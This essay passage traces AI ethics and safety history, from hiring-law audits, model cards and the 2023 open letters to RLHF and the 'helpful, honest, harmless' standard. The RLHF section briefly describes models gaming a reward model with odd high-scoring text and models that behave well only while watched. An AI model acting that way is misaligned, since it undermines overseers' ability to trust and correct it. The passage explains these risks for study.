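An employer that has been through all this can give a more definite answer than "we value fairness", but to a narrower question. The choice of metric determines which kind of equality matters, which is what ProPublica and Northpointe argued about, and the person signing the form may never learn that this was disputed. Under the guidelines, agencies should also look mainly at the "bottom line", meaning the result of the whole hiring process. A CV filter that rejects too many women may therefore attract no federal attention if later interviews even out the numbers, although the Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that a rejected applicant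 can still sue over a single stage.

Such procedures also depend on the law behind them, which the US government now opposes. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on legal questions, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the federal ban on job discrimination. According to the Justice Department's summary of the opinion, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. The person suing has to find an alternative that works equally well and produces less unequal results. The Federal Trade Commission will also no longer bring cases based on unequal effects without intent to discriminate, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

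The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines, and its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the statute stays in force, private plaintiffs and states can still use it, and more states and cities are requiring bias audits. Employers would mainly lose an officially approved way to prove that a tool is legitimate.

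### Cards, assessments and standards

Hiring had a statute and decades of court cases. For most other uses of AI, researchers and officials had to invent the paperwork.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets" in 2018, borrowing the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components. The people who create a dataset answer questions about why they collected it, whom it covers and what it shouldn't be used for. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, followed with "model cards", which state a model's intended uses and report its performance separately for different groups. One example card, for a smile detector, showed that the detector was especially prone to reporting a smile on older men who weren't smiling, which an average over everyone would have hidden.

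Model cards are now routine, and AI companies publish longer "system cards" with major releases. But using the format doesn't ensure that developers fill in every section. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often, although these include much of what critics had wanted to know.

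An impact assessment examines a system's possible harms before anyone uses it. A 2019 Canadian directive, still in force, uses one to turn a principle about accountability into requirements that depend on a system's score. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate certain decisions, and their answers place the system on one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The original directive also required the approval of the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, for any system at the highest level.

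The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST released in January 2023, covers a whole organisation. It divides the work into four functions: "govern" (assign responsibilities), "map" (work out the context and who might get hurt), "measure" and "manage". It also lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "safe" and "secure and resilient" alongside "accountable and transparent", "privacy-enhanced" and "fair – with harmful bias managed". In this framework, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.

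The framework is voluntary, though Texas now gives companies that substantially follow NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI a defence in some cases under its AI law. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That would change which harms the framework mentions but not its procedures for managing them.

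ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, goes further because a company can be certified as meeting it. The company needs an AI policy, named roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. An outside auditor checks that this system exists and works. The certificate doesn't establish that any particular model is fair or safe, and a company could follow the standard diligently and still accept risks that other people would refuse. The standard remains current, and a companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for the certifiers. Anthropic, an AI company founded by people from the safety community, announced its certificate in January 2025 as one "for responsible AI".

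### Ethics washing

"Ethics washing" means using the language of ethics to gain credit for work that has little effect. As early as 2019, Jobin and colleagues cited the suspicion that companies wrote principles to make a social problem look technical or to avoid regulation altogether.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group, called its process ethics washing. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. In the final guidelines they became "critical concerns". He blamed the influence of industry in the group, which had 52 members and, by his count, four ethicists. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. Another example came that spring, when Google announced an outside ethics council and dissolved it little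 more than a week later after employees objected to one of the members.

Defenders of procedures can grant most of this. An outsider can check whether a company published an audit and whether the arithmetic is right, but nobody can test whether the company cares about fairness. Some evidence suggests that measurement changes behaviour. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru showed that three companies' face analysis products often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again, the companies had cut those error rates by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misjudged the sex of about 31% of darker-skinned women.

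Those auditors, however, chose their own test and published the results. Outsiders may gain little when the company decides what to disclose. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 for the bias audits that New York's hiring law requires, and found 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, since employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. The reply to the charge of ethics washing therefore seems right about procedures whose results outsiders can check, but much weaker about a form that stays in a company's files.

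### The team cuts of 2022 and 2023

Several companies were also cutting the staff needed to carry out their responsible AI procedures. These cuts are usually associated with 2023, but they began in 2022. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team that September, and in November Twitter, under its new owner Elon Musk, laid off nearly all of a group that studied the fairness of its algorithms. In March 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Twitter had all cut staff from their responsible AI teams. Its headline called these employees "AI ethics staff" and the worry about losing them "safety concerns".

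The best-documented case is Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023, while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products. In a recording Platformer obtained, an executive told the team that senior management was pressing to get those models to customers very quickly.

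Closing a team did not always mean cutting jobs. When Meta dissolved its Responsible AI team in November 2023, it moved most of the members to work on generative AI. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules, and said in May 2023 that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Microsoft does not seem to have abandoned the subject, but it kept the office that wrote the rules and closed a team that questioned individual products when it had the most new products to review.

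## From near-term versus long-term to open conflict, 2018 to 2023

While companies were producing paperwork on fairness, researchers argued about which of AI's problems deserved attention. They usually called biased software and leaked data "near-term" issues and machines more capable than people a "long-term" one.

### Attempts to make peace

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". His main example of a presentist was Kate Crawford, then a Microsoft researcher, who wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that worry about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as sexism and racism in algorithms. Another was the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation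 on Mars". The two had little else in common, since Crawford studied AI's effects on society and Ng built AI systems. According to Baum, most AI researchers were presentists like Ng. Their field's grand predictions had failed before, and they feared that making more would hurt their reputations.

Many futurists reasoned that if every life counts equally, future lives count too, and there could be far more of them than people alive now. Even a small chance that AI will end civilisation would then outweigh almost any current problem. Baum applies this reasoning to the racial bias that ProPublica had reported in COMPAS, which would look minor because it may change little in the very long run. He finds it ironic that opposition to racial bias rests on the same principle of equality.

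Baum wanted people to regroup into "societalists," who would develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists," who would develop it for its own sake. Crawford and Bostrom would presumably be on the same side, against researchers who thought social effects were other people's responsibility.

Soon afterwards Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, gave each camp a practical reason to read the other's work. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) they argued that futurists should care about today's policies, research directions and collaborations because these could have a large effect on long-term outcomes. They added that people who worked on privacy or bias could use the futurists' forecasts and contingency plans.

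Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves, which they thought ran four separate choices together.

| Dimension | What people call "near-term" | What people call "long-term" |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far in the future |
| Certainty | Problems that researchers understand fairly well | Speculative problems |
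| Extremity | Harm on any scale | Very large harms first |

A current system can have a long-term impact. A hiring tool that rejects women seems to belong on the near-term side of every row, but if employers rely on such tools for decades, they could deepen inequality in ways that are hard to reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in roughly this area and thought the two-way split had led others to neglect it.

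The labels also encouraged people to answer arguments nobody had made. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI any time soon. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important the problem was and whether anyone could do useful work on it yet.

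*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, later suggested agreeing on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them. This and the earlier proposals came mostly from researchers concerned with long-term risks. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Prunkl at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and ÓhÉigeartaigh at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Presentists had less need to compromise because, as Baum noted, the public and political leaders already cared more about near-term problems.

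### "Stochastic Parrots"

The next big dispute was between ethics researchers and Google. In October 2020 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, submitted a paper to FAccT with several colleagues. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), asked whether language models, which learn by predicting text, were getting too big. Google's BERT, which the paper dates to 2019, had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By early 2021 Google's Switch-C had about 1.6 trillion.

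Bender and colleagues began with the environmental impact. By one estimate, training a single model while also searching for the best design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They pointed out that the people most harmed by climate change are often the least served by language technology.

Bender and colleagues also argued that text from the internet overrepresents younger people and rich countries, and that a model trained on it can repeat and amplify racist or sexist views. Because nobody can properly examine such a large dataset after collecting it, they advised developers to collect only as much as they could document.

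"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that language models don't understand language. A "stochastic parrot" combines words according to how likely they are to occur together, and readers supply the meaning. This matters because people may trust such text, or feel insulted by it, as if a person had written it.

Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her name off it, and by December she had left the company. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired her because she refused. Google said that the paper fell short of its standards and that the company had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 it fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying that she had broken its rules by moving files out of the company. Mitchell co-wrote the paper under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

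None of this directly involved the safety community. The two camps might have found common ground, since people in both doubted that companies should build ever larger models as fast as they could. But two of the best-known people in AI ethics had lost their jobs at a technology company after criticising its technology, which probably made them less inclined to trust a warning about AI signed by a technology billionaire.

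### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) became public on 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute said it wasn't asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on sale.

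The letter used terms from both communities. The signatories wanted developers to make existing systems more "accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". They called for auditing, liability for harm and watermarks on synthetic media, all of which ethics researchers could support. But they also warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, an idea many of those researchers thought absurd.

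The institute supported its opening claim, that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks, by citing a list of research that began with "Stochastic Parrots". Bender immediately objected that the risks "have never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" (Fortune, 2023). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing someone meant only that the person agreed with that sentence, not with the whole letter. But Bender and Gebru disagreed with that sentence because they denied that the models had anything like human intelligence.

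Mitchell made a different complaint, telling Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The four named authors published a joint reply on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that alarm and hype overshadowed them. They blamed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI already does. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility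 for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants subject to automated border checks, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

They went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The signatories had asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, and had said that "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't be making such decisions. But they never mentioned discrimination or the workers whose labour goes into AI systems, and they treated the other problems mainly as signs of something worse to come. The two groups supported several of the same policies but disagreed about their purpose.

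On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton. Baum had hoped that people who cared about AI's social effects would unite against people who just wanted to build it, but now the heads of two leading AI companies had signed a safety statement. To many ethics researchers, the safety community seemed to have sided with the industry.

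Bender answered that people should worry about the harm companies do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Fortune (2023), which quotes her, also ran a columnist's objection that some risks, such as social media's effect on young people's mental health, can affect a whole society without being able to end it.

In June more than 150 people signed a statement at FAccT's annual conference. According to VentureBeat, they included Gebru and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. They cited their community's years of research on harms such as algorithms that wrongly deny people health care, and wrote, "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future". The ethics community was now also describing its aim as safety. Nelson wrote separately that present harms and uncertain future risks both needed urgent attention.

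### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru then extended her criticism from the letters to the movement behind them. Within days of the pause letter, Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported critics' claim that longtermism had roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, was the best known of these critics. In 2024 Gebru and Torres made the full case in the journal *First Monday*.

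Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Extropians were an especially optimistic branch of transhumanists in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass people, and cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space.

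Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and an ideal of radically "enhanced" people, and that the ideal descends from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In their view, the same outlook drives both the companies racing to build artificial general intelligence and the people warning that it could kill everyone, because both assume that such a machine will decide humanity's future.

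James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had replied to early versions of this argument in 2023. They likened it to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that transhumanism also has a long left-wing tradition. The writer Ozy Brennan objected in *Asterisk* magazine in 2024 that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about a great deal.

The historical account has some basis. Yudkowsky was active among the extropians before he founded his institute, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. These ties help explain why the early safety community talked so much about humanity's distant future and so little about discrimination. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. A machine could escape human control even if everyone who first worried about it had bad motives. Many of the pause letter's signatories also had no connection with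 these movements.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product against a specification of what it should do and where. A system meant to do anything, anywhere, has no such specification, so nobody can test it adequately. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build systems for defined tasks instead. A safety engineer would recognise the argument, and many alignment researchers share at least the worry that tests can't cover everything a general system might do.

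### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Crawford's complaint of 2016 became the main charge against the safety community in 2023. Written out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. The public, funders and lawmakers have limited concern, money and time for AI's problems.
2. Warnings about extinction use up some that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
3. Present harms deserve it more, because they are real and extinction is speculative.
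4. So these warnings leave people less well protected, and experts should make fewer of them.

The journal *Nature* took largely the same position in an editorial that June. It added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to found Cambridge's centre for the study of existential risk, replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that a danger isn't safe to ignore just because it is speculative. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can disregard it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe on a space shuttle flight, but its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100, and seven people died on *Challenger* in 1986. Roughly one commercial flight in ten million has a serious accident, and Price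 offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. Even a one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

Price accepts that it is reasonable to worry, in general, that this reasoning would let a sufficiently terrible story justify any precaution, but says the worry doesn't apply here because the probabilities that experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction is too speculative to discuss. But it doesn't settle how a government should divide its budget, since a risk can be worth taking seriously and still deserve less money than another.

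Whether warnings about existential risk from AI draw anything away from its present harms is a factual question, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced by sex and political ideology. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

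Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much each would matter.

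The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause these present harms went up slightly. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

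One result from the second experiment went the other way, with people who had read about extinction rating the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed statistical significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051 against the conventional threshold of 0.05.

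The third experiment found no such drop. Based on a calculation from the published figures, its result is hard to reconcile with a fall of much more than 0.2 points. But it included no Britons, so there could still be an effect only in Britain.

The study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about biased algorithms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes similarly concludes that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones. But participants answered shortly after reading, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also give two problems the same high rating, whereas a foundation has to divide a limited budget and a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. Critics such as Crawford were at least as worried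 about funding and political attention as about public concern.

Studying these effects would require records of grants and hearings, and some way to estimate what would have happened without the warnings. The evidence so far is suggestive at best. Much of the money for work on extinction risk comes from donors close to effective altruism, who chose the cause for its scale. If they had not funded this work, they might well have paid for pandemic prevention rather than audits of hiring software. The 2023 letters also cannot explain the best-known cuts to responsible AI teams, since Meta and Twitter made theirs in 2022 and Microsoft closed its ethics and society team shortly before the pause letter came out.

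In April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded to the pause letter by promising rules for very powerful models, while distancing themselves from the letter's more alarmist passages. The final act has rules for both such models and hiring software.

### Do ethics researchers underrate future AI?

Safety researchers, for their part, complain that people in AI ethics expect too little of the technology and so leave the world unprepared for it. There is evidence for this. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that language models succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". In 2023 Gebru and colleagues dismissed "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. Jokes about Skynet look less reasonable now that language models have become far more capable than either remark would have led a reader to expect.

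The claim that models don't understand language could still be correct, because it concerns how they work and implies no clear limit on what they can do. A system that only manipulates form may be able to do a great many tasks. But then the claim isn't reassuring, since a system that can break into a computer network is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing. Gebru and colleagues also argued that talk of powerful minds wrongly shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. That is a sound point about who should be liable, but it doesn't settle whether the machine might do something its builders never intended.

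The complaint is less fair as an account of ethics researchers in general. Two of the most quoted dismissals of advanced AI came from Ng and Etzioni, who are AI researchers. Crawford's 2016 objection was mainly about priorities and would stand even if superintelligence were close. "Stochastic Parrots" warned that larger models bring new kinds of risk, at a time when few people outside the field had heard of such models.

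A researcher who badly underestimated how capable AI would become might still have been right about what to do. Documenting training data, auditing models and holding companies liable are useful at any level of capability, and the pause letter's signatories also wanted audits and liability. The underestimate matters most for work that must start before the danger arrives, such as finding out whether a model is hiding its aims. A community that thinks such a model is impossible won't do that work, just as a community that thinks discrimination is trivial won't check a hiring tool for it.

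### More than two camps

By this point, many people saw "AI ethics" and "AI safety" as opposing teams. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, AIES 2024) argues that this picture is wrong in many ways. It describes the stereotype of each group and the grievances between them, then points to shared aims, widespread goodwill and opinions too varied to divide into two groups.

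Many participants in the 2023 disputes did not fit the division into two teams. Ng and BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, belonged to neither. Ng opposed the pause as an optimist, and complained in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that "doomsayers" had framed the debate better than people like him. In July, BCS circulated a letter whose signatories rejected predictions of doom. According to Fortune (2023), it also called the pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors. Nelson signed the FAccT statement and also wanted action on future risks. Bristow and colleagues add that companies can profit from stories about powerful AI whether or not the stories are true, so a person can believe the warnings and still distrust the executives who repeat them.

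The binary better describes who trusted whom. Bristow and colleagues draw on political scientists' idea of "sorting", in which people's opinions on separate questions line up with their group. A researcher might worry about both biased hiring and runaway machines, and also think current models are overhyped. If her colleagues treat each of these views as a sign of belonging to one side, she may keep quiet about the ones that don't fit, and both groups will then seem more uniform than they are. Bristow and colleagues warn that such sorting makes destructive conflict more likely, as happened in the debates over climate change and Covid-19.

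They suggest assigning different concerns to different teams within one institution, working across disciplines, and consulting the public where that makes sense. They also want people to test disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi did with the claim about distraction. Their most unusual suggestion is that people act as "surprising validators" by saying openly when the other side is right.

In October 2023, a week before governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss AI safety, the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth group that had started out campaigning against biased algorithms. The two groups asked the United States for three policies to deal with "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats".

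## How chatbots gave both communities the same words, 2020 to 2023

More than a year before that joint letter, AI companies began training chatbots to avoid both kinds of harm. The method came from alignment researchers, and ethics researchers had already documented many of the harms. Anthropic called a model that avoided all of them "harmless".

### How preference training works

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, so it continued whatever people typed and did not reliably follow instructions. In Krueger's example from *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, someone who wanted the French for "apple" could type a list of fruits with their translations, stop after "Apple ->" and expect GPT-3 to write "Pomme". But when researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests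 for stories.

That example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI. They called GPT-3's training objective "misaligned" because predicting text on web pages is a different task from helping a user safely. To correct this, they used a three-step version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which earlier researchers had developed on simulated robots and Atari games.

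First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

Second, the contractors compared answers. They saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the estimated probability that a person prefers A is

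P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose a user asks for a joke about their new neighbours. The reward model gives answer A, a mild joke, a score of 1.5 and answer B, an ethnic insult, a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. It would predict 50% if the scores were equal and about 95% if the difference were 3.

The reward model learns by comparing these estimates with people's choices. Its error for each pair is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the actual choice. If the contractor picks the mild joke, the error is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If she picks the insult, the error is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and training then shifts the two scores much further in favour of her choice. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all of them would leave the errors unchanged.

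Third, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model may find odd text that scores well but that people would dislike, much as the robot vacuum cleaner might dump its dirt and collect it again. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted from the score a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had after the first step. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and has become ten times as likely as it was after that step. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(10), or about 0.23, so the final reward is about 1.77.

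The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were much more useful. Contractors preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI later used RLHF for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

### "Helpful, honest and harmless"

RLHF doesn't specify what makes one answer better than another. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had proposed "helpful, honest, and harmless" as a standard for an aligned AI. The Anthropic researchers chose these words because they were easy to remember and seemed to cover most of what people want from such an AI.

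"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) describes "harmless" in terms that cover both communities' concerns. A model should not be offensive or discriminatory, even through subtext, and it should politely refuse to help someone build a bomb. The paper acknowledges that some people thought alignment distracted from more pressing problems with existing systems, but argues that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless would go a long way towards reducing the social harms of current language models.

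In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) turned the standard into training data. Paid workers sometimes asked Anthropic's models for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. At other times they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language, and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers called this red teaming and mostly let the workers decide what counted as harmful. They collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

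A reward model trained on all this data gives each answer a single score. An insult or a plan for a robbery can lower the score, but the score does not show which was the problem. Anthropic therefore didn't need separate training for the harms that concerned the ethics community and those that concerned the safety community.

OpenAI's contractors filled in a more detailed form. They marked separately whether an answer denigrated a protected class, meaning a group that discrimination law protects, and whether it encouraged violence, terrorism or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Ouyang and colleagues had first asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because contractors had to guess how people would use the text.

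They also put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something harmful, and prioritized truth and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic. This training had made it better at doing what users asked, which is intent alignment, even when they asked for abuse.

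Bias proved harder to reduce. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two standard bias tests. Bai and colleagues found that their training made a model's language about all groups more positive but did not remove the bias between groups.

The contractors' disagreements also led alignment researchers to a question that ethics researchers had been asking for years. Ouyang and colleagues titled one section of their paper "Who are we aligning to?" Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and the prompts came from customers on a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that nobody could align a model with everyone's preferences at once, and that it was hard to design an alignment process that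 was fair, transparent and accountable, the three ideas that had given the FAT/ML workshop its name in 2014.

### DeepMind's lists of risks

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, brought the two kinds of risk together on paper. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks, drawing on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, gender studies and news reports. They sorted the risks into six areas:

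- discrimination and toxic language
- leaks of private or dangerous information
- misinformation
- malicious uses, such as scams and code for cyberattacks
- harms from talking to a machine that seems human
- wider effects on jobs, inequality and the environment

The discrimination category covered two kinds of harm distinguished in the ethics literature. An allocational harm deprives people of a resource or opportunity, as when software rejects a qualified applicant. A representational harm stereotypes or demeans a group, even if no one loses a job as a result.

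The list excluded superintelligence and anything that depended on abilities several years away. Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". They presented a revised version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), at FAccT, the ethics community's conference, and wrote that they expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed. These labels were a useful change from "near-term" and "long-term" because they sorted risks by the evidence for them and allowed a risk to move from one group to the other.

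In a third paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) made an explicit case for convergence. They listed harms ranging from stereotyped pictures of nurses to instructions for making a new biological hazard. They argued that ethics and safety researchers had formed separate communities partly because they expected harm at different times. Recent models were "forcing a collapse of these epistemological silos", they wrote, because the risks now had similar timescales and came from similar technology.

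The argument that technology brought the two vocabularies together is strong, because a single chatbot could both repeat a stereotype and explain a dangerous procedure. In 2016, COMPAS and an imaginary paperclip machine had almost nothing in common. But similar technology doesn't settle which harm deserves more effort. A company that lists stereotypes and biological hazards on the same page still has to decide how many people should work on each.

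Weidinger and colleagues also proposed testing at three levels. For misinformation, a tester would check whether a model makes false statements, then whether people believe them, and finally whether widespread use damages trust in the news. Most of the existing tests they collected covered only the first level. The 83 tests they found for unfair or toxic portrayals had large gaps, with little on age, religion, disability or social class. The list of risks had therefore brought the communities' concerns together faster than the available tests had.

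It was still influential. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from many documents, used the 2022 version as its starting framework, partly because researchers had often cited it and its related papers.

Harms grouped under a shared label can conflict. In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues reported that tools for removing toxic language disproportionately misclassify the speech of marginalised groups. A company that uses such a tool can accurately report less toxic output while its model gets worse at representing the people toxic language most often targets.

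### How "alignment" came to describe a product

Krueger thinks preference training changed the meaning of "alignment". The word had originally meant giving an AI goals so close to its user's that the user could safely hand over control. Many AI researchers had thought it silly to discuss a machine's goals at all. Then GPT-3, a large language model (LLM), turned out to be capable of tasks it didn't perform when asked, and alignment became a practical problem "almost overnight". Researchers began to use the word for "getting LLMs to do what we want" rather than getting them to want to do it.

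A model with the right goals may still fail because it doesn't know how to do the task, and a model with the wrong goals may behave well while people are watching. The InstructGPT paper illustrates the shift from goals to behavior. To measure honesty, Ouyang and colleagues would have had to compare the model's statements with its beliefs, which they couldn't observe, so they measured whether the statements were true. That was a sensible choice for improving a product, but it couldn't distinguish lies from mistakes.

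Krueger is more worried about what he calls the assurance problem, the difficulty of telling whether alignment has worked. He argues that when a company calls its model aligned, it means only that the model seems aligned in the judgment of the company's researchers. He adds that companies often mean intent alignment in a system that waits for instructions, which is much easier to achieve than giving an independent agent values that people could trust. He thinks the various confusions over the word all make the situation look better than it is.

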